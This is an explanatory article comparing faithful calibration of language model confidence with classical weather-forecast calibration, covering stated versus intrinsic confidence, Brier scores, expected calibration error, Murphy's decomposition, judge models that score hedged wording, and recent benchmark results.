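# Faithful calibration of language model outputs compared with classical forecast calibration

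## What is being compared: statement, intrinsic confidence and truth

A forecaster is well calibrated when events she gives a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time. Researchers apply the same standard to large language models by comparing how confident a model's answers sound with how often they are right. Since 2024, researchers have also developed a second standard, faithful calibration, which compares how confident an answer sounds with the model's intrinsic confidence in it, regardless of whether the answer is right. They usually estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer.

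A model that confidently gives the same false date every time does well on faithful calibration but badly on classical forecast calibration. What a model's own confidence could mean depends on how the model produces an answer.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any such distribution determines a probability for each possible continuation of a given text. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could begin the reply. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply ends.

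How the software picks matters a good deal. Suppose the text so far runs "Barack Obama was born in", and suppose for simplicity that a year is a single token. The model might give 1961 a probability of 0.65, 1962 a probability of 0.20, 1960 a probability of 0.10 and 1955 the remaining 0.05. Under greedy decoding the software always takes the most probable token, and the reply is 1961 every time. Under sampling it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and about one reply in three carries some other year. A setting called temperature governs the draw. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

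$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 the probability of 1961 rises from 0.65 to about 0.89, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The answers also varied on a question that didn't involve an obscure fact. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has one.

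The probability of a token differs from the probability that the model will make a particular claim, because many strings can express the same claim. For example, "1961", "August 4, 1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" begin with different tokens but give the same year. Adding up the probabilities of all such strings is impractical, so most work on faithful calibration takes the easier approach of sampling a couple of dozen complete replies and counting the ones that agree.

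### One birth year, followed through

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, take as an example a short reply about Obama. It opens with the flat statement that he is an American politician and goes on: "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The reply makes two claims, and the second carries a hedge, a word or phrase that makes a claim sound less certain. Three quantities describe that second claim. (The numbers below are invented, to show the procedure.)

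Stated confidence, S, is how sure the model says it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader who knew nothing about Obama might judge from the wording alone that the claim has a probability of 0.6, so S = 0.6. The model could also have written "60%". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) allows both words and numbers.

Intrinsic confidence, B, is an estimate of the model's own confidence in the claim, based on its behaviour or internals rather than its self-reports. Yona and colleagues decoded the original reply greedily, then sampled 20 more replies to the same question. If 13 of the 20 give 1961 in some form, four give 1962, two give 1960 and one is "Probably 1955", then 13 agree with the claim and seven contradict it, so the resampling agreement is 13/20 and B = 0.65. The repeats have to be sampled because greedy decoding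 would reproduce the original reply all 20 times, making B equal to 1 for every claim.

Correctness, Y, is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is not. Obama was born on 4 August 1961, so Y = 1.

S and B differ by 0.05, so the reply is close to faithful, and an evaluator can establish this without knowing the correct birthday. Comparing S with Y requires many claims, because a single claim is either right (1) or wrong (0) and neither value can equal 0.6. The evaluator has to collect many claims stated at about 0.6 and check whether about 60 percent of them are true. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating calibration as a property of answers in aggregate and faithfulness as a property of each answer.

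If all 20 repeats had named 1961, B would be 1 and the same hedge would be unnecessary. The opposite fault, which seems to be more common, is answering "1961" without a hedge when seven of 20 repeats disagree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but either don't hedge or hedge in a way that doesn't reflect the variation. The three birthday replies from DeepSeek-V3 fit this description, since each gives a different date and none expresses doubt. Y = 0 for all three.

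Measured intrinsic confidence also depends on what a model's provider lets an evaluator do. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) covers DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions. For each answer, it distinguishes the confidence the model states, the probability the model gives in a second call that the answer is true, and the agreement among repeated answers. Agreement is calculated from three further replies, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The DeepSeek repeats ran at temperature 0.8, but the Sonnet repeats ran at the provider's default because its interface accepts no temperature setting. An agreement of 2/3 may therefore mean something different for the two models.

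Comparing S with B raises another problem. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues define "I am confident" to mean that the model would likely give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it would likely give a conflicting one. But most people take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is probably right. The 2024 definition of decisiveness uses this ordinary meaning, since decisiveness is the probability a reader would give a claim judging only by its wording. Requiring S to equal B therefore means matching how likely a claim sounds to be true with how consistently the model repeats it, a choice that needs to be justified.

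### The comparison that goes by the wrong name

Classical calibration compares the statement (S) with the truth (Y), and faithful calibration compares the statement with the model's intrinsic confidence (B). Comparing B with Y shows whether the answers a model repeats most often are also the ones most often right. Papers tend to call this calibration too. The clearest example is *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), in which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, and measured "calibration" on it in two ways. They asked models for a best guess with a percentage attached and plotted the percentage against accuracy, which compares S with Y. Then they asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, took the most frequent answer, and plotted its frequency against accuracy, which compares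 B with Y.

The models consistently overstated their confidence in the plot of stated percentages, but in the plot of frequencies, the answer frequency of o1-preview, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, roughly equaled its accuracy. The description of o1-preview as "calibrated" therefore applies to its answer frequencies, not to the percentages it stated. These models date from 2024, but overstatement has persisted. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a confidence prompt adapted from SimpleQA's and finds that models across families consistently give high confidence to incorrect answers.

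Faithfulness has to be measured by comparing S with B directly, which neither of the two SimpleQA plots does. The stated percentages exceed accuracy, so if the frequency with which the model repeats an answer matches accuracy, the percentages must exceed that frequency too. But this follows only on average, and only if both plots cover the same answers, whereas the second plot covers just the most frequent answer to each question.

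| Comparison | Name | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| S with Y | Classical calibration, also "factual" calibration | Many claims and an answer key |
| S with B | Faithful calibration | An estimate of B for each claim, and no answer key |
| B with Y | Also "calibration" in Wei and colleagues | An estimate of B for many claims, and an answer key |

### Where the terms come from

The comparison of S with Y comes from weather forecasting. Historians long took W. E. Cooke's 1906 work as the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, until Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, pointed to forecasts from more than 200 years ago with probabilities or odds attached. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. As a result, meteorologists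 had very large sets of stated probabilities to check against what happened, which other fields lacked.

The Brier score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a statistician at the US Weather Bureau. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group's probability with how often it rained. He concluded that the two were related but that the forecaster should adjust his scale. This was a test of classical calibration, though he did not call it that. The paper opens with a different worry, that a forecaster who knows how his work will be scored may start "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he thinks will occur. Brier also called this "hedging". In work on language models, the term refers only to how a statement is worded.

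The gap between statement and opinion, S and B, was already a concern in 1950, but Brier had no way to observe it. A forecaster who is asked the same question 20 times will remember his first answer, so Brier could only design a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their opinions. A language model starts each new conversation without the previous one in view, so an evaluator can ask it the same question repeatedly.

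*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2022) applied the comparison used in classical forecast calibration to the wording of chatbot replies. It calls a model linguistically calibrated when the confidence or doubt it expresses in words matches the likelihood that its answer is right or wrong. Annotators labelled answers to trivia questions from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, for both how confident they sounded and whether they were correct. The bot answered 29 percent of the questions confidently, and only 14 percent of those confident answers were correct. The researchers then trained a predictor of correctness on the model's internal representations and used its output to control how confident the reply sounded. Although this procedure used the model's internals, its target was correctness,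 so "linguistic calibration" in this sense compares confidence stated in words with truth.

In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva defined faithful response uncertainty by the gap between how decisively a model states each claim and its intrinsic confidence in that claim, so a reply can hedge too much as well as too little. They argue that calibration against truth suits language models less well than classifiers, because a classifier is trained to predict the labels used to check its confidence, whereas a language model is trained to predict text and then tested on facts. Calibration also requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, which models do worst where a warning would matter most. A model that cannot distinguish them at all can only be calibrated by hedging every claim equally, which makes the hedges useless. Its intrinsic uncertainty, by contrast, is in principle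 always available to it.

Yona and colleagues imagine a model that learned from conspiracy channels and has absorbed a falsehood so thoroughly that it repeats it every time. To be calibrated, the model may have to hedge the claim heavily, which would misrepresent its internal state. They count this loss of truthfulness against calibration. A reader of the falsehood might disagree, since the hedge would still be a useful warning. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues openly accept the loss of this warning. They call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by giving models more knowledge.

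The name faithful calibration comes from Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), who in *MetaFaith* contrasted it with "factual" calibration, the alignment of confidence with accuracy. They used the 2024 measure, credited two other groups with studying the alignment it measures at about that time, and extended the tests to 16 models and 10 datasets. "Faithful" has a second use in research on reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies faithful calibration to these traces, but other researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer, whatever confidence it expresses.

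To decide how much to rely on a model's "I'm fairly sure", a person needs to know how evaluators measure S and B and how reliable those measurements are. It also matters whether a model can have one kind of calibration without the other in practice, and not only in thought experiments about conspiracy channels. Brier already wanted forecasters to report what they thought, which raises the question of whether faithful calibration is a new property or an old requirement checked in a new way.

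## Checking stated probabilities against outcomes

Researchers have applied meteorologists' method of checking forecasts to language models with few changes. But a language model usually states the probability that its own answer is right, whereas a weather forecaster states the probability of an external event, and this difference affects how to interpret the scores.

### The procedure, with twenty answers

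The evaluator first defines the event precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. For example, "at least 1 mm in the airport gauge between midnight and midnight" is much less open to dispute than "rain tomorrow". For each occasion, the evaluator collects a probability before the outcome can influence it, then records the outcome as 1 or 0. Finally, the evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's probability with the share of its events that happened.

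A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that she uses,

$$E[Y \mid S = p] = p$$

Since Y is either 1 or 0, its average over a group of predictions is the share that came true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same condition to the confidence a model states in its answers.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90 percent confidence on ten of them and gets eight right, and it states 60 percent on the other ten and gets four right. A perfectly calibrated model would have gotten nine and six right. A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. This model's points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

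Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into a single number. It averages the gaps between stated probability and share correct, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_k - \bar{s}_k\right|$$

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, N is the total, and the barred letters are the share of the group's answers that are correct and the group's average stated probability. The two groups are the same size and have gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. ECE is the most common calibration measure in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

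### Calibrated and useless

Suppose a second model also gets 12 of the 20 right and states 60 percent confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Weather forecasters have long known that they can stay calibrated by looking up how often it rains in June and announcing that figure every day in June. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such forecasts are "calibrated by construction" but often lack sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. For a yes-or-no event, a sharp forecaster uses probabilities close to 0 or 1. They say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

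The Brier score, the average of (S − Y)² over all the forecasts, is sensitive to both. For the first model, the 90 percent group contributes eight squared errors of 0.01 and two of 0.81, and the 60 percent group contributes four of 0.16 and six of 0.36. These add up to 4.5, which divided by 20 gives a score of 0.225. The second model is perfectly calibrated but has a worse score, 0.24.

Brier made the same comparison in 1950 with ten real rain forecasts. He counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones. The forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. He also warned that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster commits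 to the extreme categories.

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, where ȳ is the overall share of events that happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - s_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

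Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. For the first model, reliability is 0.025, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24, and 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

Siegert also shows a simpler way to get the same numbers, which is to replace each stated probability with the success rate of its group, so that 90 percent becomes 80 and 60 becomes 40. The recalibrated forecasts have a Brier score of 0.20. Reliability is the amount by which recalibration lowers the score (0.225 − 0.20 = 0.025), and resolution is the difference between the constant forecast's score and the recalibrated score (0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04).

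| Forecasts on the same 20 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated (90 and 60 percent) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated (80 and 40 percent) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant (60 percent) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last column, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Recalibration that moves 90 to 80 and 60 to 40 leaves AUROC unchanged because the answers stay in the same order.

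This gives the two faults very different practical weight. Zhu and Ebert, in a short guide for forecast verifiers, point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. If a model's "90 percent" has meant 80 percent on hundreds of similar questions, a user can read it as 80. If the model says "90 percent" equally often for right and wrong answers, no translation will help. (Resolution and discrimination can come apart in one odd case. A model whose least confident answers were reliably its best would have good resolution and an AUROC below 0.5.)

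### Why honest reporting gets the best expected score

A short calculation shows that the Brier score gives forecasters no reason to misreport their opinions. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability b and reports s. By her own lights, she expects a squared error of (1 − s)² with probability b and of s² with probability 1 − b:

$$\begin{aligned} E[\text{score}] &= b(1-s)^2 + (1-b)s^2 \\ &= b(1-b) + (s-b)^2 \end{aligned}$$

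She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when s = b. If she believes 0.65 and reports 0.65, she expects a score of 0.2275. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.29.

Many sensible-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the evaluator uses the distance between s and Y instead of its square. With a belief of 0.65, an honest report has an expected distance of 0.455, while a report of 1 has an expected distance of 0.35, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

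ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The first model in the example could have reduced its ECE from 0.15 to zero by stating 60 percent for every answer, but its stated probabilities would then no longer have shown which answers were more likely to be correct. The same change would have worsened its Brier score by 0.015. A low ECE reported alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated confidence is useful.

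A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the forecaster's best policy, but an evaluator who sees only S and Y can't tell whether she followed it. A bad score may come from an honest forecaster with inaccurate beliefs or from a well-informed one who misreported hers.

### When the event is "my answer is right"

Three people who forecast whether it will rain in Seattle tomorrow are all forecasting the same event. But if three language models answer a trivia question and each gives a probability that its answer is right, they may be forecasting three different events, because each model is judged on its own answer, which might be 1961 for one model and 1962 for another.

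Different language models' scores aren't strictly comparable. Gneiting and Raftery note that competing forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations, since some situations are easier to predict than others. A more accurate model has, in effect, an easier set of events to forecast. If it is right 95 percent of the time, it can state 95 percent for every answer and get a Brier score of 0.0475 without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.24 from the same strategy.

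The Brier score doesn't reward a model for giving its best answer. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four options. If it picks the first option and accurately reports its 40 percent confidence, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it picks the last option and accurately reports 10 percent, its expected score is 0.09, which is lower and therefore better. A model that always gave wrong answers and assigned them a probability of zero would have a perfect Brier score. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy alongside the Brier score, and anyone who trains a model on such a score also needs to reward correct answers.

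The event being forecast also depends on when the model gives its number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for an answer from A to D together with a whole number from 0 to 100, and their prompt explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means guessing randomly among the four options. The event is that the chosen letter is right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked for a number before the model had attempted the problem, so the event is that the model will succeed, whatever answer it gives. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, also asked beforehand, but accepted only yes or no. Their data can show whether a model says yes more often to the questions it gets right, but they include no stated probabilities to check.

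(They also use "calibration" to mean what this section calls discrimination, and say so. Papers that don't say so are a common source of confusion.)

The wording of the prompt also affects what a stated number means. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt defines the model's number as a probability. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked for an integer on a scale from "no confidence" to "absolute certainty". A person might answer 70 for "fairly confident" without meaning that she expects to be right seven times in ten. Testing such a number for calibration treats it as a probability, though the prompt only implied that it was one.

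Forecasts of outside events avoid most of these difficulties. If a model gives a probability that a bill will pass by March, it does not have to choose an answer first, and its score can be compared directly with that of any person or model that forecast the same bill. The evaluator must either wait for the outcome or, if it is already known, make sure the model could not have read about it.

### Where the measurement goes wrong

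The most common problem is too few cases. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80 percent on ten questions, it will often get seven or nine right, and sometimes six or ten. On average, its success rate will miss 80 percent by about 10 points through luck alone. With 100 questions, the average miss falls to about three points. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, chance misses in opposite directions don't cancel, so even a perfectly calibrated model will almost always show some calibration error. The gaps of 10 and 20 points in the 20-answer example are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

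Small samples also make recalibration look more effective than it is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that Murphy's split, computed from a finite set of forecasts, gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. In the extreme case, every forecast has a distinct value, so each group contains one event and has a success rate of 0 or 1. Recalibrating to those rates produces a perfect score that would not carry over to new questions.

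ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the model in the example had got seven of its 60 percent answers right instead of four, it would be 10 points underconfident in that group and 10 points overconfident in the other, for an ECE of 0.10. If the same 20 answers form a single group, the average stated probability and the share correct are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero.

Murphy's terms also change with the number of bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, recomputed the terms with 1, 2, 5 and 10 bins for 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. Reliability and resolution were both zero with one bin and grew with more bins. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25 percent more than the actual Brier score, because grouping different probabilities together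 discards the differences within each bin. The Brier score itself doesn't use bins and stayed at 0.19, so it is a better starting point for researchers who want a number that doesn't depend on such choices.

Language models make the grouping problem worse because they use so few distinct values. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, using questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common made up 78 to 92 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68 percent of questions. With ten bins of equal width, most bins are empty or nearly so, and the ECE depends almost entirely on the bins near the top of the scale.

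Bunching on a few values does not in itself make probabilities miscalibrated. Weather forecasters have long issued probabilities in round tenths, and a model that gave only 60 or 90 percent could be perfectly calibrated. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79 percent of the questions where its stated confidence was 100 percent, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of those where its stated confidence was 95 percent. Dai and Wang suspect that the number a model gives most often is partly a default, unrelated to the question. In support of this, when they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' answers stayed clustered near the top. They also found that, for every model they tried, a scale of 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than 0 to 100 did. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that the stated confidence captures all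 the available information.

Grading errors are easy to mistake for errors in confidence. If a model states 95 percent on 1,000 answers and 950 are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But if errors in the answer key cause one in 20 of the right answers to be marked wrong, only about 900 will count as correct, and the model will look five points overconfident. As models become more accurate, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

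Khaitan and colleagues had to make such corrections by hand. They asked a model to settle open mathematical conjectures, and two of its solutions worked only because the questions as written left out conditions. One question allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial. Changing whether those two solutions, among 92 problems, counted as successes or failures moved the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.72, but the Brier score only from 0.347 to 0.350. When successes are rare, one or two grading decisions can substantially change a measure that compares successes with failures.

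Evaluators also need a rule for scoring refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25 percent confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the score of any model that refuses hard questions. But many of the refusals in their test came from models declining to reproduce copyrighted text, so they scored a model that knew the word but withheld it as if it had guessed.

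### How well recent models do

The older findings are mixed. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image and text classifiers of the time were overconfident. Moran and Whiting summarise the later work on language models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large models were reasonably well calibrated in aggregate. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models' stated numbers could be better calibrated than their internal token probabilities, but Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated confidence was systematically too high across providers and prompts. All of these models are now several generations old.

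*ConfidenceBench* is more recent and tests 15 models, dating up to early 2026, on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asked three times each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from famous books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

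The table below shows some of the results. The last column is the Brier score each model would have got by stating its accuracy as its confidence on every question, which equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
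| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini answers correctly more often, while Claude's stated confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude's stated confidence removes 43 percent of the error that a constant forecast would have left, compared with 28 percent for Gemini's. The volunteer was right less often than either model but removed a larger share of this error, though one person's results are weak evidence about people in general.

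ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25 percent. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. This sounds damning, but a random guesser has the advantage of being wrong three times in four and knowing it. Claude Opus 4.1 falls short of the guesser, yet its confidence still beats a constant statement of its own accuracy, so it carries some information about which answers to trust. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails both comparisons by a wide margin. Most of its answers came with a confidence either near 25 percent or above 80, and it was right only slightly more than half the time.

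Some models were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models tended to give a probability of 25 percent but were right considerably more often. This suggests either that they had more relevant information than their stated probabilities reflected or that the wrong options were easier to spot than the question-writer intended. The questions are private, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

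On Dai and Wang's more familiar public tests, ECE ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for a small Qwen model, and AUROC from 0.88 down to 0.74. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.15 on these tests, while its preview version had an ECE of 0.086 on *ConfidenceBench*. A calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions with a particular prompt, so quoting it as a fact about the model alone is a mistake.

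Models make much larger errors when they predict what they will be able to do. Khaitan and colleagues ran the test closest to weather forecasting, because the outcomes did not yet exist when the model stated its probabilities. On 12 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and assigned a probability to each. It then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers dropped eight problems that had already been solved and five that had no clear right answer. The model's stated probabilities for the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine.

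| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 percent would have scored. Applying Murphy's decomposition to these five bands gives a reliability term of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Nearly all of the excess error is miscalibration that a correction could remove. The grouping hardly matters in this case because every band errs in the same direction, so the ECE equals the gap between the average stated probability and the average outcome.

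The stated probabilities were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how many would be solved. AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75 produced four of the nine solutions, a success rate of 24 percent against 7 percent for the rest. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start from the top of the list and ignore the percentages. However, the ranking was tested on only nine successes, and several were related, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The model also chose its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50 percent or more, which tends to select cases where it has overestimated its chances. The original request was for problems it could settle in one or two focused sessions, but the actual effort ran for almost three weeks with several copies working in parallel. The extra effort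 should have made success more likely, so the forecasts may have been even further off as predictions of success in one or two sessions. These results don't show how well the same model would forecast an election or a price, which doesn't depend on its own ability.

Moran and Whiting question what such rankings reflect. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the models in pairs. If a model's answers reflect its own abilities, it should outperform the other model on questions where it answered yes and the other answered no. This advantage was close to zero, and it disappeared after they adjusted for differences in overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models' answers seemed to reflect a common estimate of difficulty and to differ mainly in how readily they answered yes. Finer-grained confidence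 ratings might have shown more than yes-or-no answers did. But if the result holds, a model can achieve a respectable AUROC by recognising questions that are hard in general, without any access to its own confidence.

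## Turning hedged language into a number

The models in these tests gave numbers because the prompts asked for them, but most replies contain only words. An evaluator who wants to compare "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" with anything else must first give it a value of S. The simplest method, which Mielke and colleagues used to some extent, is to ask whether the claim carries a hedge. Yona and colleagues object that this puts "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" in the same group. Their own measure, decisiveness, separates the two because it is a reader's probability for the claim, judging only by the reply:

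$$\text{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

Here A is the claim, R is the reply and Q is the question. They call this *perceived* decisiveness because a reader assigns the probability, and two readers may assign different ones.

### Using a second model as the reader

Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so a second language model, called the judge, reads them instead. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra. They gave it a few scored examples and instructed it to extract the claim and score it from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues used two prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one to list the claims in a reply and another to score each claim.

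Each claim in a reply needs its own score because a hedge usually covers only part of the reply. In the Obama reply, the plain claim should score about 1 and the hedged one perhaps 0.6, so a single score of 0.8 would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

Yona and colleagues also tried asking the judge "Is this statement decisive?" and using its probability of answering yes as the score. This worked less well, and some providers don't reveal those probabilities. Their method covers only explicit hedges. They left aside statements that express doubt by giving alternatives, such as "He was born in 1961 or 1962."

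A judge can misread a hedge by attaching the wrong number to the word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models eleven probability words, one at a time, and compared the probabilities they assigned with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but read the other words as somewhat more probable. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but made them differ more from one another, so two evaluators with different judges may get different values of S from the same text.

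A judge's knowledge of the subject can also distort the score, S. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that seven of ten models could translate uncertainty phrases much as people do, but that the models' readings shifted much more than people's depending on whether the statement was true. Suppose a judge gives "I think he was born in 1961" a 0.7 and "I think he was born in 1962" a 0.5 because 1961 is correct. S then depends partly on whether the answer is right, so the model under test will look better calibrated than its wording deserves. It will probably look more faithful too, since models tend to repeat right answers more consistently than wrong ones.

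### Checking the judge against people

Both groups checked their judges against the same survey, which Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider describes in *Perception of Probability Words* (University of Illinois). He asked his social media contacts what probability they attached to 17 phrases, and 123 people answered, most of them undergraduates. About 86 percent of their answers ended in 0 or 5.

| Phrase | Median answer (percent) | Middle half of answers (percent) |
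|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 90–98 |
| We believe | 75 | 65–85 |
| Likely | 70 | 65–75 |
| Probably | 70 | 60–75 |
| About even | 50 | 50–50 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 10–30 |
| Improbable | 10 | 5–22.5 |

The 17 phrases don't include "I think" or "I'm not sure", though chatbots use such phrases constantly. The survey therefore can't show whether 0.6 is the right score for the Obama reply.

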